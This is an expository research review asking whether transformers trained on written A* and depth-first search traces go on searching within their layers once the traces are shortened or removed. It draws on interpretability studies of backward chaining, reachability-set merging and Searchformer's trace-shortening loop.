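# Whether Search Persists Inside Neural Networks After Training on Explicit Search Traces

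## What would count as search surviving inside a network?

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Transformers can learn to solve puzzles by writing out a search, listing the moves they try, including dead ends, before giving an answer. In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to do this using logs of a classical route-finding algorithm, failed paths included. Such a log is called a search trace. Traces can run to thousands of tokens, and every token takes computing time, so researchers have also trained models to shorten the trace or leave it out. Training a model to answer without the steps it used to write is called internalization, whatever mechanism the model ends up using.

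A network trained on explicit search traces may still search in its inner layers when it no longer writes out the steps. It may instead use a different algorithm that reaches the same answers, or map the problem directly to an answer. The output looks the same in all three cases. The difference matters for mesa-optimization, the worry that a trained network may itself be an optimizer with its own objective, because the original definition of such an optimizer is based on internal search.

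### Why a written token buys more computation

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then reworks the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

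xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Attn(xₗ₋₁) + MLP(x′ₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector after layer l, and x′ₗ is the vector after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP has added its own. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model outputs a token based on those scores. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to its input and runs again.

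Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In *Searching for Search*, a post on how one might look for search in transformers, NicholasKees and janus (2022) concluded that the number of layers therefore strictly limits how many sequential steps a model can take before it must output something. Writing tokens gets around this limit, because a result from the top layer returns to the bottom as an input token for the next pass. A six-layer model that answers immediately can do six layers of serial computation, but if it writes twenty tokens first, it can chain 126 layers (twenty passes for the tokens and one for the answer, at six layers each). The written tokens also serve as storage, since the model can attend to them later. A model that loses its trace therefore loses both serial computation and storage, and any remaining search has to fit into its layers.

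### A search worked by hand

Search, in the sense that matters here, means generating several candidate states or plans, evaluating them, and choosing among them by a goal or score. A graph with five edges is enough to show it: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→G. The start is S, the goal is G, and C is a dead end. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes and, when the branch fails, returns to an earlier vertex to try another, which is backtracking. Written out, the record might look like this:

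```
S → A → C          dead end
back to A          no other edge
back to S
S → B → D → G      goal
answer: S B D G
```

A solution-only model, trained on problems and answers with no trace, writes just the last line. The only decision in that line is choosing B over A, because after B there is only one way to go. If the model searches this graph at all, it has to do so before it emits B.

The algorithm in Lehnert and colleagues' traces was A*, which dates from 1968 and is choosier about where it looks. A* keeps two sets of vertices: a frontier of those it has found and not yet explored, and a closed set of those it has explored. At each step it takes from the frontier the vertex n with the lowest value of

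f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path from the start to n and h(n) is a guess at the remaining cost to the goal. It moves n to the closed set, adds n's neighbours to the frontier, and stops when the vertex it takes out is the goal. Provided h never overstates the remaining cost, the path it returns is the cheapest. Textbooks call h(n) a heuristic. "Distance estimate" is the safer name, because "heuristic" also means a rule of thumb that takes the place of search, and both meanings come up constantly in this subject.

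Every edge has length 1, and the distance estimates are 2 for S, 1 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for G. A* then runs as follows.

| Step | Vertex moved to the closed set | Frontier afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 1 = 2; B: 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | A | B: 3; C: 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | B | D: 2 + 1 = 3; C: 4 |
| 4 | D | G: 3 + 0 = 3; C: 4 |
| 5 | G | C: 4 |

Depth-first search visited C and then backtracked. A* added C to the frontier and scored it but never expanded it, because a node with a better score was always available. Both searches generated C and passed it over, but an observer looking only for a visit to C followed by backtracking would miss the A* search.

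### Four things the network could be doing

Suppose the model now answers S B D G with no trace. It might be searching serially across its layers. An early layer would bring up A, the next would follow it to C, a later one would detect that C has no exit, and a still later one would turn to B. This is inefficient in a transformer because, as NicholasKees and janus pointed out, layers do not share weights. The model would have to learn a routine such as "check whether this vertex is a dead end" separately in every layer that needs it. A serial procedure could also start from the goal. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed and found to chain backward to a bounded depth. On the example graph, this procedure would go from G to D to B to S. It would never reach C, and it would have no alternatives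 to compare, because G, D and B each have only one predecessor.

A network could also work out in parallel which vertices can be reached from which others. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found this method in small transformers trained to name the next vertex on the way to a goal. Each vertex's position holds a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges the sets. On the example graph, the edges give S the set {A, B}, A the set {C}, B the set {D} and D the set {G}. After one merge, B's set is {D, G} and A's is still {C}. Only B's set contains G, so the answer is B. Because the sets can double their reach at each merge, the number of vertices covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

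Kim, He and colleagues call this search, which is defensible because the network ends up with two candidates and a test that separates them. But most of the computation does not use the goal, and no part of it corresponds to following a branch and backtracking. If a model that had learned to write depth-first records worked this way, some form of search would have survived, but not the depth-first search in its training data.

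The network might instead use a direct heuristic, a learned mapping from problem to answer that neither generates nor compares alternatives. With the edges in the order given above, "name the vertex on the left of the next-to-last edge" yields B, but shuffling the edges breaks this rule. A better rule, such as "avoid a neighbour whose own successor has no exit", amounts to looking two steps ahead, and there is no sharp border between a rule like that and a very shallow search. Adding an edge C→E, where E is another dead end, reveals the rule, because C then has an exit and the rule no longer distinguishes A from B.

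The remaining possibility is recall. The network has met this graph, or one very like it, and has stored the answer.

Direct heuristics and recall are both forms of amortization, which replaces fresh computation for each problem with a mapping learned in advance. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of chess openings with a program that looks ahead. The program can be much shorter than the book and could in principle find the same moves, but it takes more computation to run. Training favors search because it takes less to store and carries over to new problems, but it also favors stored mappings because they fit easily into a fixed number of layers.

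### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear map, that learns to read some property out of hidden states. One could run a network on thousands of small graphs, label each graph by whether the start's first neighbour leads to a dead end, and train a probe to recover the label. If the probe works on new graphs, the information is in the hidden states, but the probe may have computed the label itself. The hidden states contain the graph's edges, so a strong enough probe could solve the graph without the network having done so. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also warned that a flexible probe may memorize patterns from its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it can only memorize. If it does about as well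 on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the network.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the output matrix, normally applied after the last layer, and applies it to a hidden state from a middle layer to get the ranking of tokens the model would give if it stopped there. If token A ranks first at layer 3 and token B ranks first from layer 5 onward, A could equally be a candidate that the network considered and dropped or a first guess from crude cues that later layers override. Barez and colleagues add that middle layers may store information in a format the output matrix does not fit. The tuned lens helps with this by learning a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the final output and tends to skip over the intermediate computation one wants to see.

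Both of these methods only read the network, so finding out what it uses requires intervening in its computation. Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by overwriting it with zeros or an average value, to see whether the behaviour changes. It is imprecise because a hidden state carries many kinds of information and ablation removes them all. Activation patching instead replaces the state with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If copying a state from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

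A suitable counterpart to the example graph replaces D→G with C→G, which makes A the correct first step instead of B. If copying one hidden state from a run on this second graph into a run on the original changes the output from B to A, that state was enough to determine the first step.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that sufficiency and necessity call for different experiments and that neither implies the other. If two components each carry the verdict "A is a dead end", knocking out one changes nothing, even though the network uses both. Networks also contain backup components that compensate when the usual one fails. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, patching one component can flip a decision that no single ablation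 can change. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the component is idle.

With these tools in hand, the four possibilities make different predictions.

| Mechanism | Does C show up where the network chooses B? | What should interventions do? | What happens on harder or unfamiliar graphs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial search across layers | Yes if it runs forward: as a candidate in some middle layer, then as a failure. No if it runs back from G | Changing the verdict on C turns the answer to A, but only before later layers have used it | Every extra dead end costs layers; accuracy drops when the layers run out |
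| Parallel reachability | Yes, as a member of the sets for S and A, with no moment of visiting or leaving it | Putting G into A's set makes A an acceptable answer | Extra dead ends cost no extra layers; distance to the goal is what counts |
| Direct heuristic | Only if the cue happens to involve C | Changing the verdict on C does nothing; changing the cue changes the answer | Right while the cue holds, wrong when it breaks, even on easy graphs |
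| Recall | Only as part of the pattern of the whole graph | Changing a single fact gives no sensible new answer | Right on familiar graphs however hard, near guessing on new ones however easy |

The prompt names C, so a probe at C's own position will find C in all four cases. A probe would be informative if it found, at the position where the network emits B, that A leads to C and C leads nowhere.

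The last column is also less decisive than it looks, because a network can run a real algorithm and still fail just outside the range it was trained on. Kim, He and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one must search from the start to settle the choice, which is two in the example. A model they trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but nothing higher. The limit evidently came from the training data rather than a lack of layers, since training on the full range, up to 20, gave near-perfect results.

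### Right answers, readable steps and search

A network searches when it generates alternatives, compares them and rejects some. Researchers in this field tend to confuse this with the claims that the model's answer is right and that someone can decode the intermediate steps from its hidden states, neither of which is about search.

Correct answers are very weak evidence of search, because all four mechanisms produce S B D G. Decoding future steps from the network's activations is stronger evidence, but it can succeed without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read the model's future tokens well in advance, but nobody would say that the model plans.

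Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe can read information from a language model's hidden state even when the model barely uses it. They had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes on the hidden state at the line break, before the second line begins. The probes could read the coming rhyme in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This shifted up to 63 per cent of completions to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, because those two models drew the rhyme directly from the first line's rhyming word.

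A network can pass the patching test without searching. Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes what comes before so that the word fits. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, they found features for "accountant" that led the model to write "an" rather than "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies a similar rule and classifies anything that influences the later word without shaping the earlier ones as improvisation. The Qwen model plans by this standard, but it could do so while representing only one noun throughout. The test does not check whether the network also considered "bookkeeper" and rejected it.

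A test for search has to check this. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist on planning in game-playing agents that separates what a probe can recover, such as the consequences of moves several steps ahead, from what the agent does with its plans. The second part covers whether the agent refines its plans over successive rounds of internal computation, revises a route that is infeasible or inferior, and extends several partial plans in parallel. For the example graph, the evidence would have to show that the hidden states contain both branches and an evaluation of each, and that the output changes accordingly when an experimenter swaps the evaluations.

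*Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (2025) recommends listing candidate search algorithms in advance, then testing them against attention patterns and hidden states. This method can miss an algorithm that nobody listed. NicholasKees and janus note that a learned search might not handle vertices or moves at all. It could work on compressed descriptions of the problem, or on constraints that any solution must meet, much as a chess player looks for threats before considering moves. A linear probe for C would find nothing in such a network. That result would rule out only candidates in the format the probe can read, so it would not show that the network does no search.

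The literature's terminology makes this harder to follow. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) use "internal search" to describe a model writing a search tree into its output, branch by branch. They call the search internal because no outside program steers it. Every step appears in the output, so the result doesn't show what a network does when it writes nothing.

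"Internalize" has the same problem. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses it both for training a model to write search traces and for models that give the plan for a small maze directly. Because these direct models do about as well as models that write out a search, the paper concludes that they are "capable of internalizing the reasoning process". But a good shortcut for small mazes would produce the same accuracy. Li and colleagues' survey defines implicit reasoning as generating a hidden trace and then answering from it, which assumes that the trace exists. Yet the survey also reports work by Lin and colleagues that attributes much of the success of implicit reasoning in arithmetic to shortcut learning, which may involve no hidden trace.

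## How much search can a transformer do without writing anything down?

A model that stops writing its trace can search only within its layers. The best evidence of how much search those layers can do comes from two small transformers, because researchers have worked out in detail how each one finds a path. Both have six layers and were trained only on problems and answers. They show what a network learns without being taught a search procedure, so they serve as a baseline for models trained on traces.

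### Climbing back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt listed a tree's edges in shuffled order, then named a leaf as the goal and the root as the start, and the network had to output the path from root to leaf. It got the whole path right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees. It had trained on 150,000 of roughly 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

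Writing the path node by node is little help at a fork, where the network must work out within a single pass which child leads to the goal. Going down from the root would mean trying several children. Going up from the goal is simpler because every node has only one parent. For this reason, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, treats finding the path from goal to root as a step that has to come first.

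Suppose the path is R→P→Q→T→U→G, with R the root and G the goal. In layer 1, attention copies the first node of every edge to the position of the second, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies G to the last position of the prompt, where the answer will appear. In layer 2, the last position attends to the edge that ends in G and copies its other end, U. Layer 3 does the same with the edge that ends in U and adds T. Layers 4, 5 and 6 add Q, P and R. The chain has now reached the root, and the network outputs P, the node just below it. Brinkmann and colleagues call the whole procedure "backward chaining" and the attention heads that add each node "deduction heads".

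Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account in two ways. First, a linear probe recovered complete edges from the position of the second node almost perfectly after layer 1 (an F1 score of 1.00, where 1 is the maximum), compared with 0.11 before it. Second, they used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made these swaps and recovered close to 100 per cent of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. This is much better evidence than the probe, because it checks what each head contributes to the answer.

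Paths in these trees can be more than ten edges long, and for those the network has two further mechanisms. The first uses what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions that hold nothing the network still needs, such as a comma or a node whose information has already been copied elsewhere. Each register position starts its own backward chain from some node in the tree. The choice of node cannot depend on the goal, which comes later in the prompt, and a given position mostly picks the same node label from one tree to the next. The second mechanism, in the last layers, joins these chains to the one at the final position. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register holds A→E→B, they overlap at B and together give a path from A to G. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register states after layer 4 with states from another tree, the change had no effect for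 goals up to four steps away, very little effect at five, and did substantial damage beyond that.

The other mechanism is a one-step lookahead. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children and lower the scores of leaves. A leaf that is not the goal is a dead end, so this improves the network's prediction when backward chaining has not reached far enough. It works fairly well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few forks. It would not help in the earlier example of a route from S to G, because both neighbours of S have a successor.

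As on the small S-to-G graph, there is only ever one way to extend the chain from the goal, so the main mechanism isn't search. The register tokens come closer to search, since they produce pieces of path that the network may or may not use, and the one-step lookahead does compare children. But the lookahead is a rule of thumb that the network falls back on when the exact method runs out of layers. The account is also incomplete, because Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. They report only preliminary evidence that it handles other orders similarly.

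### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In a general directed graph, a vertex can have several predecessors, so tracing edges back from the goal no longer gives a single chain. Kim, He and colleagues trained their next-vertex networks on graphs like this, with up to 41 vertices.

In each layer of these networks, attention selects a vertex at the edge of the current set and merges in the set stored at that vertex's position. Kim, He and colleagues traced this process along the path to the goal in one trained network. In layers 1 and 2, each vertex mostly copied from the vertex one step before it, in layer 3 from two steps before, and in layer 4 from four steps before. The sets therefore covered one step, then two, four and eight. They contained the vertices from which a given vertex can be reached, so this network worked backward from the goal. Another network, trained on a narrower range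 of problems, merged backward in some layers and forward in others. Kim, He and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

They did not have to guess the algorithm before extracting it from the network. Their method takes one problem at a time and goes through these steps:

1. Run the network normally and record everything it computes.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight feeding the final position to zero, and then to a large value. Keep the weights whose change noticeably lowers the score of the network's answer.
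3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or the attention already marked as important.
4. For each weight kept, alter the prompt one feature at a time, for instance by replacing a vertex's name with an unused one. If the attention changes, it depends on that vertex.
5. Starting from the input, link these operations into a graph. Drop any operation that needs information no earlier step has delivered, and any that does not lead to the answer.

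A problem counts as explained if every vertex on the correct path reaches the final position through an unbroken series of merges. The method explained between 92 and 99 per cent of problems for the network trained on a full range of difficulties, but never more than 5 per cent for an untrained network, so it does not find merging in just any network.

However, the criterion applies only to the correct path, so it shows that the network assembles the route to the goal by merging, but not that the sets for the wrong branches affect the decision. Kim, He and colleagues propose that the network merges sets at all vertices at once, and they acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside. Graph problems seem to encourage this mixture. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes transformers that combine tokens into larger structures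 layer by layer and also rely on structures memorized in training.

Whether a network learned to merge reliably depended on its training graphs. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A network trained on them was right 93 per cent of the time on problems that needed four steps of lookahead, but only 26 per cent of the time with five. Kim, He and colleagues therefore built graphs in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. They made the wrong branches at least as long as the right one, and added extra vertices and edges so that simple cues, such as how many edges a vertex has, would not reveal the answer. A network trained on these graphs scored at least 96 per cent at every lookahead.

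Even this network did not merge as efficiently as it could have. Only about 70 to 85 per cent of its merges joined the largest sets available, because it had more layers than its problems required. Kim, He and colleagues use this to explain why their network trained on shorter lookaheads failed just beyond its range. They argue that training did not push it to learn bigger merges than its training problems needed.

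With the number of layers fixed at eight, Kim, He and colleagues trained 14 networks from different starting weights for each maximum graph size, up to about 50 vertices. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum size rose. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, networks with 60 million parameters reached an early plateau sooner than networks with one million, but had no consistent advantage in getting from there to the full solution. Letting the network read and extend a written record of a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were then enough, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. The difficulty in these experiments was therefore mostly in learning the algorithm, since the networks had enough layers to carry it out.

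### Six layers against a written trace

Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network climbs one level per layer but only five levels in total, because the first layer joins up the edges. The merging network does much better, since a set that starts with one vertex and doubles in every layer can hold 2⁶ = 64 vertices after six layers. The copying distances that Kim, He and colleagues observed are slightly less efficient, and continuing their pattern through layers 5 and 6 would give a reach of 32 steps.

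Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 gives other growth rates. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides which pairs of vertices are connected. It proves that L layers are enough for vertices up to 3^L steps apart, and that L layers with non-negative weights can go no further. The reach triples with each layer because each vertex has a set of vertices it is known to reach, and two vertices can match when their sets overlap. If each set extends r steps, the two vertices can be 2r steps apart, and copying the other vertex's set adds another r. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27, as the proof predicts, and both failed beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps. Training on too many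 graphs beyond the limit pushed the simplified network towards a shortcut based on counting edges.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer that performs depth-first search and checks before each move whether any neighbour leads to the goal within a fixed distance. With k ≥ 3 layers, it looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. The construction shows that this much lookahead is possible but does not set an upper limit, and it uses several layers for preparation and the search rule itself.

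| Mechanism | Reach with L layers | Reach with six layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining (Brinkmann and colleagues) | L − 1 | 5 steps | Found in a trained network |
| Set merging (Kim, He and colleagues) | 2^(L−1) | 32 steps | Found in layers 1 to 4 of a trained network, continued here to layer 6 |
| Lookahead before each depth-first move (Ma and Sojoudi) | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 9 steps | Mathematical construction |
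| Connectivity in a simplified transformer (Ye and colleagues) | 3^L | 729 steps | Proof, with experiments on two and three layers |

A six-layer model that writes a 2,000-token A* trace before its answer can chain 12,006 layers of computation instead of six. Without the trace, the distance the search can cover shrinks much less than the serial computation does, because a trace handles vertices one at a time while the merging network handles them together.

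A*, however, compares costs at every step, which neither of the reverse-engineered networks had to do. Brinkmann and colleagues' trees have only one path to the goal, and Kim, He and colleagues accepted a step along any path to the goal. Ma and Sojoudi state explicitly that their reachability test does not select the shortest path. A network could in principle store costs along with its sets, but these experiments give no evidence that one learns to. They show that a few layers can determine whether a goal is reachable, which is only part of what A* works out in its trace.

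### The depth that training actually finds

Large language models have many more layers than these networks, yet when they have to answer immediately they plan only a few steps ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from the start and the goal is at the end of one. The model had to name the first vertex on the right branch. Since the branches look alike, it could do better than guessing only by finding the path that connects the start to the goal. Each model was trained on a single branch length, with only the answers as supervision.

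A small eight-layer transformer learned branches of three steps but failed at four, and increasing it to 32 layers made no difference. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. Xu and colleagues could prompt but not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. With worked examples in the prompt, it did better than chance up to seven steps and failed at eight.

These limits seem to conflict with the lookahead of 20 that Kim, He and colleagues got from six layers. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training problems. A mixture of easy and hard problems lets a network learn one step of the procedure and then extend it, whereas problems of a single depth provide no useful signal until the whole procedure works. Their own results support this explanation. Models trained on five-step problems went on to solve some problems of up to eight steps, while models trained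 directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The limit is thus mainly on what a network can learn from answers alone, and a network that has learned a procedure can run it somewhat beyond the depth it was trained on.

Written steps can also supply the missing signal. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write the path backward from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after about 20 training updates. They then taught the small transformer in the same way and removed the written steps one by one. Without writing, it now managed six steps on graphs with two branches, but only three on graphs with three to five branches, no more than it had learned from answers alone. So this network could learn to carry out a taught procedure within its layers, but only for the simplest graphs. The written steps contained no wrong turns, so they were not a search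 trace.

On problems deeper than those they had trained on, the fine-tuned language models often named a vertex on the correct branch but too far along it. This mistake accounted for 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A chain that starts at the goal and stops before it reaches the start would produce this mistake. In the small transformer, on graphs with four or five branches, attention also moved from the goal in the early layers back towards the start in later ones. Xu and colleagues call this backtracking, by which they mean following edges back from the goal, without abandoning any branch. The attention patterns are weaker evidence than Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps because they do not show that the model's answer depends on where it attends.

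### Why a surviving search may contain no backtracking

None of the mechanisms found inside these networks backtracks from a failed branch to try another. Backward chaining never enters a wrong branch, and set merging can process the wrong branches at the same time as the right one.

The limited number of layers gives a reason for this. Xu and colleagues count the steps each strategy would need on a star graph with k branches of length m. Following the branches one after another takes up to about k × m steps, while working back from the goal, or following all the branches at once, takes m. With five branches of five steps, that is up to about 25 steps versus 5. The exception is a graph with two branches, where a network could check one and, if that one doesn't reach the goal, pick the other by elimination. A deep network might also have enough layers for a short serial search when there are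 few branches, and these results don't rule that out. But there is little reason to expect training to favor serial search when a parallel method needs fewer layers.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can perform depth-first search with backtracking if it can read its own trace. In their construction, one attention head finds the neighbours of the current vertex and subtracts every vertex already in the trace. Another head uses the trace to find the vertex the search came from. The first head's score is higher, so the model moves forward whenever an unvisited neighbour exists and backtracks otherwise. They also proved that training can produce this behaviour, although they fixed the first layer in advance and used specially designed training graphs.

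A model of this kind holds very little of the search in its layers beyond a rule for choosing the next move. The text records where the search has been and how to get back. If training then removes the text, the model no longer has that record and cannot continue the same depth-first search. It has to learn another way to reach the answer, and if that method is a search, it will probably look more like Kim, He and colleagues' merging sets than like the trace the model used to write.

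## What do models learn from written search traces, and from shortening them?

Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer to imitate written traces of A* search. It then learned to write traces about a quarter shorter, and its answers got no worse. The missing lines may have recorded work that the network now does in its layers, or work that it never needed to do. The same uncertainty applies to later models trained on written searches, though better measurements exist for a few of them.

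### What Searchformer writes

A "create" line in a Searchformer trace adds a state to the frontier, and a "close" line moves one to the closed set. After the word come the state's coordinates and its two costs, g and h. With letters in place of coordinates, the A* run on the earlier five-edge graph becomes:

```
create S  c0 c2
close  S  c0 c2
create A  c1 c1
create B  c1 c2
close  A  c1 c1
create C  c2 c2
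close  B  c1 c2
create D  c2 c1
close  D  c2 c1
create G  c3 c0
close  G  c3 c0
plan   S B D G
```

In a full A* trace, the letter c marks a number as a cost, but the trace does not include the sum f = g + h or any comparison between states. To write "close B" rather than "close C", the network has to find the frontier state with the lowest sum within its forward passes, and the trace records only the resulting choice.

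Lehnert and colleagues compared two kinds of model on each type of puzzle. One kind writes a search trace and then a plan, and the other writes only the plan. The first puzzles were mazes with walls on 30 to 50 per cent of the squares. In one version, A* broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had one correct trace, which a model had to reproduce token for token. The models that wrote traces did this on more than 90 per cent of the test mazes, even though the traces were long.

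The solution-only models produced much shorter outputs but were less accurate. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, their accuracy fell sharply, while that of the trace models stayed fairly high. A solution-only model matched the weakest trace model only with the largest training sets. Even a trace model with 15 million parameters beat a solution-only model with 175 million. The accuracy gap was wider on larger mazes.

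Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to computation. A trace model can compute for as long as each maze requires, whereas a solution-only model has to learn direct correlations between mazes and plans, many of them spurious. But the traces also gave the network much more to learn from, and Xu and colleagues found, using paths written backward from the goal, that written steps can teach a procedure that answers alone do not. The comparison changes both the amount of computation and the training data. One way to separate their effects is to remove the trace from a model that has learned with it. The Searchformer experiments did not do this, but Meta researchers later tried it with a model called Dualformer.

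### Sokoban and the shortening loop

The harder test was Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Lehnert and colleagues used 7 × 7 grids with two boxes. Some A* traces for these small puzzles approached 100,000 tokens, so they kept only those of up to 10,000. This time A* broke ties at random and added new states in random order, which gives one puzzle many valid traces of different lengths. A model trained on such data also writes different traces when sampled repeatedly, and the shortening loop depends on this variety:

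1. Sample 32 traces, each with its plan, for every training puzzle.
2. Take the shortest one that ends in an optimal plan. If it is shorter than the puzzle's original trace, put it in the new training set; otherwise keep the original.
3. Fine-tune the model on this set for 10,000 steps.
4. Use the new model to sample again.

After three rounds, the traces on test puzzles were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than A*'s. The table gives results on 200 unseen puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved optimally if at least one of 64 sampled answers contains an optimal plan, so these are not success rates for a single attempt.

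| Model | Parameters | Solved at all | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45M | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| With A* traces | 45M | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| After one round of shortening | 45M | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| After two rounds | 45M | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| After three rounds | 45M | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution-only | 175M | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| With A* traces | 175M | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | 757M | 96.5% | 92.2% |

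After three rounds, the 45M model scored 93.7 per cent, against 92.2 per cent for a solution-only model almost 17 times its size, but the difference is only three puzzles and well within the error margins. The large solution-only model solved the most puzzles if longer plans also count. In Sokoban, then, training on traces let a small network perform well, and a large enough network did nearly as well without them.

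Nearly all of the accuracy gain came in the first round, while the traces kept getting shorter in the second and third. Some of that gain may be due to more training, since the comparison includes no model trained for the extra steps on unshortened traces.

### Why did the traces get shorter?

The model must have learned something that predicts which choices keep a search short, because its traces were shorter than A*'s on puzzles it had not seen. Lehnert and colleagues averaged the length of all the model's samples that ended in an optimal plan and compared this with the average of an equal number of A* runs. Lucky tie-breaking does not explain the difference, because although keeping the shortest of 32 samples fills the training set with runs of randomized A* that happened to take the right branch early, that luck does not carry over to new puzzles.

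The model might have learned only a good rule for breaking ties. When several states have the same f, A* usually finishes sooner if it takes the one with the largest g, which tends to be nearest the goal. The randomized A* baseline did not use this rule.

In Sokoban, a move shifts at most one box by one square, so h never drops by more than the cost of the move. Under that condition, every A* run closes all the reachable states whose f is lower than the cost of the best plan. A rule for ties can reduce only the number of closed states whose f equals that cost. On the example graph, the best plan costs 3 and A has an f of 2, so A* always closes A. A trace that closed only S, B, D and G would not be an A* run under any rule for ties.

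Lehnert and colleagues say that Searchformer no longer imitates A*, but they support this with trace lengths, which alone cannot show whether the traces are shorter than A* could produce by breaking ties differently. Because Searchformer writes both costs, its traces could be checked for states that A* would have had to close. The model should also be compared with the shortest of 32 A* runs on each puzzle and with A* using a good fixed rule for breaking ties, but both controls are missing.

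They do report a second measure that comes close to the first of these controls: the length of the A* trace divided by the length of the model's shortest trace. This ratio was 0.92 before shortening and 1.34 after three rounds. If the A* length were also the shortest of many runs, a value above 1 would mean that the model's shortest trace was shorter than even the shortest A* trace. But the definition does not specify which A* run is used.

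If the saving goes beyond ties, the model may have learned a better way to rank states. For example, a box pushed into a corner that is not a dock can never come out. The distance estimate in these experiments ignores this, so A* may keep exploring arrangements of the other box after the puzzle is lost. A network that had learned to treat a cornered box as a bad sign could skip those arrangements. It would be using a direct heuristic to judge states while still writing out its search.

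The remaining explanation is that some of the exploration moved into the hidden states. The network might follow a push several moves ahead within its layers, find that the box gets stuck, and write nothing about it. The encoder, which reads the whole puzzle before any output appears, and the decoder, which writes the trace, have eight layers each, which leaves room for some of this lookahead. But the trace would look the same if the network had recognized the bad position without looking ahead, so counting written steps cannot distinguish the two. Lehnert and colleagues did not examine any hidden states.

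The loop does not distinguish between these explanations. It filters outputs by their length and by whether the plan is optimal, without checking that the trace is a valid search. Any omission that leaves the plan intact therefore passes, whether the network did the omitted work without writing it out or didn't need it.

### Learning from searches that fail

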